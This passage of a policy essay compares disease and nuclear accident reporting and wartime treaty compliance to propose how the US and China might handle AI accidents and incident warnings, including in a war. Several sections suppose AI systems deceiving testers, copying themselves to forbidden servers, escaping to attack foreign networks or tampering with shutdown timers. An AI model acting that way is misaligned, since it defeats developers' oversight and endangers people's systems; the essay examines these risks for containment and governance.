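| Close ties (*a* = 0.8) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Weak ties (*a* = 0.1) | 0.55 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 1 |

The well-connected country gains by reporting, while the isolated one does better to hide the outbreak unless WHO will publish the news anyway. In that case, the isolated country suffers the ban whether or not it reports, and reporting first at least keeps it from being caught in a lie.

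Ge tested the prediction using WHO's outbreak bulletins for 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, with votes in the UN General Assembly as the measure of each country's political distance from the United States. After the reform, reporting rose among countries distant from the United States and its allies, but not among those distant from China or Russia. The estimated effect was about four times as large in the most detailed analysis as in the simplest, so its direction is more certain than its size.

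### Why some governments report

Governments report more readily when others would find out anyway, when a report brings help, and when it brings little punishment. Japan could not have hidden the Fukushima accident, and reports of meningitis rose when reporting brought vaccine. Governments were less ready to report Chernobyl, SARS and the Nyonoksa explosion, which threatened them with embarrassment, economic loss or the exposure of a weapon.

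South Africa fits this pattern less well. Britain had barred its travellers in December 2020 after its scientists announced an earlier variant, so the government had good reason to expect another ban if it reported a new one. But independent scientists discovered the new variant and routinely published their sequences, so ministers had little chance to suppress it. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with country transparency?*, a statistical study, likewise linked the lag between unofficial and official reports to countries' civil liberties and level of development, though it used development data from a single year.

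Companies and local officials also often conceal an accident from their national government before that government conceals it from other states. Chernobyl's director misled Moscow, and local officials in China had reason to fear blame for bad news in both 2003 and 2019. Think Global Health pointed out that proposals to reform the health regulations after COVID-19 mostly addressed technical capacity and did not address these domestic barriers. If a company tells its government about half of its accidents, and the government passes on half of those, the rival state hears about only a quarter.

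### An accident that leaves no cloud

Outsiders eventually detect radioactive dust and viruses, but they may never detect an AI accident. If a model deceived its testers or copied itself to a forbidden server inside its developer's own network, there might be no evidence outside the company. Even an agent that attacked foreign computers might leave no sign of which company had built it. Hugging Face found out about the 2026 breach because it was the victim.

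An AI report can also reveal more than a health report does. Explaining how an AI agent escaped could expose what a laboratory's best model can do and where its defences failed, whereas South Africa gave away no military secrets when it described Omicron.

Suppose a government loses 5 units from reporting an accident, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and 10 from being caught hiding it. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 50%. Help and legal protection for governments that report lower that threshold.

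| Arrangement | Net cost of reporting | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| No help or protection | 5 | More than 50% |
| Help worth 2 to the reporting state | 3 | More than 30% |
| The same help, and limits on use that save another 2 | 1 | More than 10% |

The figures are invented, but they show how reporting depends on the chance of discovery. An agent loose on foreign networks might have an 80% chance of being discovered, and a government would report it under any of these arrangements. None of them would lead a government to report an accident that never left the laboratory, where the chance of discovery might be 5%. The calculation also shows why the penalty should be for concealing an accident and not for having one. If being caught led to a loss of only 5, the same as reporting, a government with no help on offer would gain by staying silent whenever it had any chance of not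 being caught.

Mengesha treats the nuclear and health systems as models for AI but notes that AI harms often don't fall into such clear categories, and that those systems built trust over decades. A list of AI accidents that states must always report, like the list of four diseases, would therefore have to be short. It should also omit the nuclear convention's last condition, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could decide that it was not significant to other states.

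### Independent detection

A procedure modelled on the health regulations could handle accidents that do leave traces. A cloud provider, a security company or a victim could report a suspicious agent to a neutral office, which would ask the likely home government to confirm it within a fixed number of hours. If that government refused to answer, the office could send the technical details to other governments. Each country should also be able to report a rival's agent found on its own networks, as states must report infected travellers from abroad. The incident channel, as Bessent described it, covers only warnings about a government's own models.

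Washington would probably resist letting an office publish without consent, since it has just rejected a mild extension of WHO's powers. Beijing has a different reason for caution. Ge found that WHO's power mainly changed the behaviour of countries politically distant from the United States, because those countries could expect the harshest response. If American companies did most of the detecting and American allies did most of the punishing, Chinese officials could reasonably see the system as aimed at them. An office that accepted evidence from both Chinese and American firms, and published its standard of proof, would partly address that objection.

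Reports of accidents inside a laboratory have to come from a different source, most likely an employee. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, recommends legal protection for officials and scientists who reveal suppressed outbreak data. An equivalent rule for AI would protect an engineer who told the national duty office about an accident the company had hidden, though it would be harder to enforce in China.

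### Limits on what the recipient may do

WHO generally may not pass a government's report to other states until the event becomes an international emergency, spreads across borders or meets one of a few other conditions. This lets a government consult WHO about an event that may turn out to be harmless. A neutral AI office that advised laboratories in confidence could adopt a similar list of exceptions.

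A warning that contains little worth exploiting protects its sender more reliably than a promise not to punish does. States were already supposed to avoid unnecessary interference with travel under the health regulations, but they closed their borders to southern Africa within days. In a US-China agreement, a government that promised not to use a warning as grounds for new chip controls would face the same temptation, and it could always claim another reason for the controls.

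The office that receives reports should also have no part in deciding penalties. "If we are perceived as the policeman, doors will be closed," WHO official Guénaël Rodier told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2006). Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that a country with little reason to report outbreaks will not look for them properly either. Similarly, an AI company that faced heavy fines for every accident it found might run fewer tests.

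### Help that a rival would accept

The governments that adopted the nuclear notification rules also adopted a companion, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), at the same session. For AI, the equivalent of a vaccine would be help that a government could not easily supply for itself during an accident. For example, foreign cloud companies could shut down the accounts an escaped agent was using, and other laboratories could share a fix for the same flaw.

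Help should come only on request. China refused WHO's request for an on-site SARS investigation, and it would be very unlikely to let American engineers into a data centre. Washington would be just as unwilling to admit Chinese engineers. Blocking accounts abroad requires no such access. It would also reward the reporting state immediately, unlike a vague promise of future goodwill.

### Company to company

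Companies can sometimes warn each other faster than their governments can agree on a message. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989 to exchange fault reports and inspect one another's plants in confidence. An operator can learn from a near miss abroad without any government having to admit it. AI companies share fewer commercial interests because they compete for the same customers, but a list of addresses to block reveals little that a competitor could sell.

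Such a route needs legal protection in both countries. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that much of the internet relied on, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The warning let programmers around the world start fixing the flaw. A month later, according to Chinese media, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. An agreement on AI incidents should therefore let a company warn its foreign counterpart and its own government at the same time, and bar either government from punishing it for doing so.

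## What has survived great-power war, and which AI safety tasks could

A company-to-company warning is lawful only while the agreement that permits it is in force, and a war would immediately put the agreement's status in doubt. In 1817 a British court called treaties "perishable things" that end when hostilities begin. International lawyers have since moved far from that view, but it is much easier to keep a treaty legally in force than to get enemies to act on it.

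### What war does to treaties

The main modern statement of the law is the *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its central rule is that an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, whether between the enemies or between one of them and a neutral state. A lawyer works through four steps to decide whether a particular treaty continues, because the Commission did not presume that every treaty does.

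1. If the treaty has terms about war, those terms apply.
2. If it has none, the ordinary rules of interpretation may supply an answer.
3. If they don't, the lawyer considers the treaty's subject, purpose and number of parties, and the scale and length of the war.
4. A list of twelve kinds of treaty helps with the third step, because their subject suggests that they continue at least in part.

The list includes treaties on the laws of war, borders, the environment and diplomatic relations, as well as treaties that set up international organisations. It has no entry for treaties that limit weapons. An AI agreement might fit under "multilateral law-making treaties", but its drafters could avoid arguments over whether it does by using the first step and stating in the agreement that incident warnings continue in wartime.

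Even then, a state defending itself may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its defence, unless the treaty was meant to apply in war. An aggressor may not suspend a treaty if doing so would benefit it. In a war between the United States and China, both would claim self-defence. The Security Council is supposed to identify the aggressor, but either state could veto its finding.

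The articles are also only a draft. According to Caflisch's *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, the UN General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and left open whether to turn them into a convention. They cover only written agreements governed by international law. As far as is publicly known, the incident channel of September 2026 is based on two separate government announcements, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

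A treaty can legally survive a war even if the cooperation it governs stops. The International Law Commission quotes two letters from 1948 on the legal effect of war. In one, Britain's Foreign Office wrote that war merely suspended technical treaties between enemies, such as the postal and telegraph conventions, and that they revived automatically with the peace. In the other, the US State Department took much the same view and added that such treaties had stayed in force with neutral countries throughout. The postal treaty between Britain and Germany therefore remained valid during the six years in which they exchanged no ordinary mail.

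A warning line has to work during a war, unlike a postal union, which can resume afterwards. Even if the line stopped working, an agreement that remained legally in force would spare the two governments a new negotiation after the war and keep neutral members bound in the meantime. Enemies can also make new agreements while they fight, as they do for prisoner exchanges, sometimes through a neutral state.

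### Gas, submarines and bombers

How enemies behave in war depends less on the texts of their agreements. Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares three limits that states tried to keep in the Second World War: on gas, on submarine attacks against civilian ships, and on bombing civilians. Only the limit on gas held between Britain and Germany.

| Limit | Treaty binding both | Could both retaliate in kind? | Did either military want to break it? | Result |
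|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 1925 Geneva Protocol | Yes | Not much | Held |
| Submarine attacks on civilian ships | 1936 London protocol | Unequally, since Britain depended far more on shipping | The German navy did | Collapsed by August 1940 |
| Bombing cities | None specifically on air attack | Yes | The British air force did | Collapsed during 1940 |

The fourth column gives Legro's explanation. He argues that the beliefs and customs of each armed service, which he calls organisational culture, account for the pattern better than the balance of power or international norms do. Germany's submarine officers believed that sinking merchant ships could win the war. Britain's bomber force had justified its independence from the army and navy by its ability to strike the enemy's homeland. Gas, by contrast, slowed an advancing army, and few senior officers on either side had built their plans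 around it.

Culture also affected how each side treated accidents. According to Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, a set of anonymous student notes on an earlier article by Legro, a military uses an accident as a reason to escalate when escalation would bring the kind of war it already wants to fight. On 24 August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and within two weeks Germany was attacking London on purpose.

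An accidental release of mustard gas during the Second World War did not lead either side to begin using gas. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was secretly carrying the gas. The gas killed more than 80 people, some because doctors did not know what they were treating. The Allies knew the gas was their own.

Fear of retaliation, the obvious rival explanation, fits Japan's use of gas but not the bombing. Japan used gas extensively against China, which could not reply in kind, and hardly at all against the United States. But EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, points out that the threat of being bombed did not stop either side from bombing. The review also notes that historians still need to explain why the Axis states held back, so Legro's account of the German side may not settle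 the question.

### A century of wars

Three limits in one war are a small sample. Morrow (2009) assembled a much larger one in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He paired each state with each enemy it fought and, with Hyeran Jo and other researchers, judged how well it had kept the rules towards that enemy on nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners. Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War was therefore judged separately from France's treatment of German prisoners.

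In 947 cases with enough evidence to judge, states complied fully in 41%, committed only minor or infrequent violations in 32%, committed serious violations often in 21%, and more or less ignored the rule in 6%. States kept the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and those on civilians worst. Morrow attributes this ranking largely to who can break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian, but soldiers can use gas only after commanders issue it. When individuals can break a rule on their own, the enemy cannot easily tell whether a violation reflects indiscipline or policy, and retaliation escalates.

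The record of compliance on gas is probably less impressive than it looks. Morrow and Jo counted a state as complying if specialist histories didn't report that it had used such weapons. They did this even for states that had none, reasoning that those states could have made some.

Several other results bear on AI safety.

- Violations come early. The daily risk that a state would break a rule for the first time fell by more than half in the first month of a war, and to about an eighth of its starting level within a year.
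- Retaliation is quick. Once one side had broken a rule, there was about a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days.
- It mostly stays within the subject. Morrow found little sign that states answered violations on one subject with violations on another, though he calls this evidence weak.
- Ratification works best in pairs. When both enemies had ratified a treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's conduct. The record was worst when only one had.
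- More intense wars had worse compliance.

Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) adds that ratifying a treaty made democracies more likely to comply but had no such effect on other states. Ratification by the United States would therefore be a better predictor of its compliance than ratification by China alone, which would predict little. If both ratified, each side's behaviour would depend more on the other's.

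The third result is encouraging for delinking. If enemies can keep one rule while breaking others, a warning line could keep working after a promise about cyberattacks fails.

### Limits nobody negotiated

Some wartime limits existed without a treaty. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot talk can still settle on a limit if each can guess which one the other will expect. That favours simple, visible limits, such as a river boundary or a ban on a whole class of weapon. Both sides can work out "no gas" separately, but "a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

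His main example was the Korean War, in which the United States and China fought on opposite sides. American aircraft mostly avoided attacking Chinese territory beyond the Yalu River, and the communist side did not attack American bases in Japan. Soviet pilots secretly flew against the Americans. The Americans knew but kept quiet, because a public accusation might have forced both governments into a larger war.

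Tacit limits still need a threat behind them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes how soldiers in quiet sectors of the First World War trenches sometimes fired to "just miss", which kept the peace and showed that they could hit their targets. It adds that such truces did not develop outside trench warfare.

Few AI limits would be simple and visible in Schelling's sense. A ban on attacking the duty offices might qualify, because a wrecked building is easy to see. A ban on training dangerous models would not, because neither side could tell from outside what the other's computers were doing, or be sure that both meant the same thing by "dangerous".

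### How much did the institutions do?

Treaties alone did not produce the restraint. Britain and Germany had both accepted the submarine rules that Germany then abandoned. The United States refrained from using gas throughout the war, although it did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975.

Morrow's figures are the best evidence for the treaties. On the four subjects where individual soldiers have the least scope to break the rules, both enemies complied fully in 57% of pairs when both had ratified, and in 37% when neither had. But no treaty on bombing ever came into force, so every bombing case falls into the second group, which may explain part of the gap. States may also ratify the rules they already mean to keep. Chilton notes in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* that studies conflict on whether these laws change behaviour.

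The evidence suggests that the great powers didn't use gas against each other mainly because few officers wanted it and both sides could retaliate. The treaty probably helped by setting a clear limit before the war, when it was easier to negotiate one. But designers shouldn't expect a treaty to prevent something that generals badly want.

For AI, this makes the content of a limit more important than its legal form. No commander wants an agent that ignores orders and might attack his own networks. A ban on releasing self-spreading agents without a reliable way to stop them could therefore fare somewhat like the ban on gas. A cap on the size of new models would fare more like the submarine rules, since military planners may well believe that a better model could win the war.

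### The five tasks compared

| Task | What it needs from the enemy | Military value | Would self-interest alone sustain it? | Nearest counterpart | Grade it might survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing research | Nothing, once published | Low to high, depending on subject | Using old work, yes; publishing new work, often not | American physicists' silence on fission from 1940 | Great-power war for existing work; sanctions for new exchange |
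| Tests and standards | Agreement on a text | Low for vocabulary, high for tests of dangerous abilities | Using old texts, yes; writing new ones, no | ISO and its predecessor | Great-power war for existing texts; limited war, barely, for drafting |
| Incident warnings | An office or neutral carrier that accepts messages | Low for a list of addresses, high for an explanation | Only if the accident threatens both or looks like an attack | Postal notices and prisoners' mail | Limited war; possibly great-power war in a very short form |
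| Joint testing | People, access and trust | High | No | Weather reports | Frozen talks; sanctions only with a legal carve-out |
| Mutual limits | Restraint, and proof of it | Very high | Only if leaders fear losing control more than losing the war | Submarine rules | Sanctions, if inspectors can still travel |

These grades are judgements, and the one for incident warnings is the least certain, because AI accidents don't give either side something to bargain with, as prisoners do. A milder rupture offers some support for that grade. In February 2023, with relations at their worst in decades, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It ended the inspections and data exchanges but said it would stay within the numerical limits for the time being, and would continue notifying Washington of ballistic missile launches under a separate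 1988 agreement.

The two countries were not at war with each other, so this is evidence only about the second grade. But the order in which things failed is suggestive. Access ended first, the limits remained for a time without proof that they were being kept, and the narrow notices that kept a test launch from looking like an attack continued. It also helped that the notices had their own agreement, because Russia might have suspended them with the rest of New START if they had been part of it.

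### Limits on development

Keeping mutual limits is the hardest task, since a state could lose the war by doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed drafts of such limits. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to be catastrophic.

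The draft would put a council led by the United States and China in charge. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Members would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and check on the researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

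Members would first try to enforce the agreement through diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, they could disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The draft agreement is meant to last until researchers can show they know how to control such systems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it might fail sooner, because a government that suspects a hidden project elsewhere may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence itself.

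War would make that choice much more likely. Arms-control treaties usually let a state leave, after some months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and a great-power war would qualify. A government might also leave without giving notice. Morrow found that states that break a rule tend to do so early. The chips would still exist under the draft, so a state could start a forbidden training run soon after expelling the inspectors.

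War would also weaken the enforcement terms. Sanctions add little pressure between countries that are already bombing each other. Disrupting a rival's AI project is a last resort in peacetime, but in a war each side would be trying to do it anyway. Neither could tell whether an attack on its data centre was punishment for a violation or part of the war, and a state that expects to be attacked whether or not it complies has less reason to comply.

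Even a cap that both sides kept would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the factor would be 27 after three years of war, so a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations when the war began. The restrictions on research are supposed to prevent this, but neither side could interview the other's researchers during a war to check compliance.

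Parts of the agreement might survive a war if they were written to stand alone. The Commission's articles allow a state to suspend some clauses of a treaty and keep others if the clauses are separable. The drafters could state in advance that inspections lapse in a war between members, while the ban on uncontrolled self-spreading agents and the duty to warn remain. This would be a much smaller agreement than Scher and colleagues want, and they would rightly object that it leaves out the main danger, a race to superintelligence. Their proposal also has to prevent the war, or at least take effect early enough that neither side is close to a decisive system when the fighting starts.

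### How an AI war would differ

The postal bureau in Bern had no value as a target, but AI companies would be obvious targets because the same laboratories and data centres that would detect an accident also serve the armed forces. An attack could cause the accident it was meant to exploit, for example by destroying the systems that monitor an agent while copies of it keep running elsewhere. Engineers would then struggle to tell an accident from sabotage, and a warning sent by mistake could reveal that an attack had worked.

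States would also have less time to act. Britain and Germany needed months to arrange prisoner exchanges through neutral diplomats, whereas an AI agent can spread in hours. Rendall and colleagues expect military AI to leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and warn that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks have already compromised it. Its officials would then be even more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and would have little time to discover their mistake.

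The third difference seems to favour cooperation, since an AI failure could threaten both sides at once. But great powers at war have faced a common danger before, and the precedent is poor. In 1918 influenza spread through every army on the Western Front and killed tens of millions worldwide. Censors in the warring countries played it down to protect morale and hide the weakness of their troops, while newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely.

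The 1918 influenza is an imperfect parallel, because there was no vaccine and a warning from Berlin would have given London little to act on. An enemy given a list of an AI system's network addresses could block them the same day. Still, the governments of 1918 treated the disease mainly as a military secret, and a government that had lost control of an AI system might treat that loss the same way.

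### Preparations that need no contact with the enemy

War cuts off contact first, so the safest preparations are those that each side can finish beforehand or carry out alone. The simplest is to publish methods for containing or shutting down an agent, because these stay usable once public, as standards do. Officials tend to classify such work when relations worsen, so each government would have to decide early which methods it wants its rival to have in a war.

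The rules on naval mines are a model for technical agreement. In a 1907 Hague convention, states agreed that a free-floating mine must become harmless within an hour after its user loses control of it, and an anchored one as soon as it breaks its mooring. They also promised to announce the position of mines they no longer watched "as soon as military exigencies permit". That wording let navies delay almost indefinitely, and mines sank many neutral ships in the First World War. But navies could follow the design rule without cooperating during the fighting, and they had a reason to, because a mine that broke loose threatened their own ships too.

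Militaries could adopt the same rule for AI agents that they send into enemy networks. Each agent would need a fresh authorisation every hour or so and would stop without one. Since a capable agent might tamper with a timer inside its own software, the authorisation should control something outside the agent, such as access to the computers it runs on. The rule would not restrain an agent that had already copied itself to machines beyond its owner's control, and each side would still have to trust the other to comply.

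A government could also warn its enemy without a live line by publicly posting a signed notice in the agreed form. The enemy could check the signature with keys exchanged in peacetime and block the listed addresses without replying or admitting that it had read the notice. Everyone else would learn of the accident too, so governments would use this method only when the danger was serious.

Planning for the end of the war takes the least effort, but governments seldom do it. Under the Commission's articles, a suspended treaty can resume at one state's request, while reviving a terminated one requires a new agreement. An AI agreement should therefore provide that war may suspend but not terminate it. It could also set the first step for resuming cooperation, such as a meeting of technical staff in a named neutral city within 30 days of a ceasefire.

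That first meeting would urgently need to arrange the removal of what the war had left behind. When the Second World War ended in Europe, the surrounding seas were full of mines, and Britain kept thousands of German sailors in service under its supervision until the start of 1948 to help clear the mines. A war fought with AI could leave AI agents and backdoors in the computer systems of both countries' hospitals, banks and power grids. The people who put them there would be best placed to find them, provided both militaries had kept records of what they released and where.
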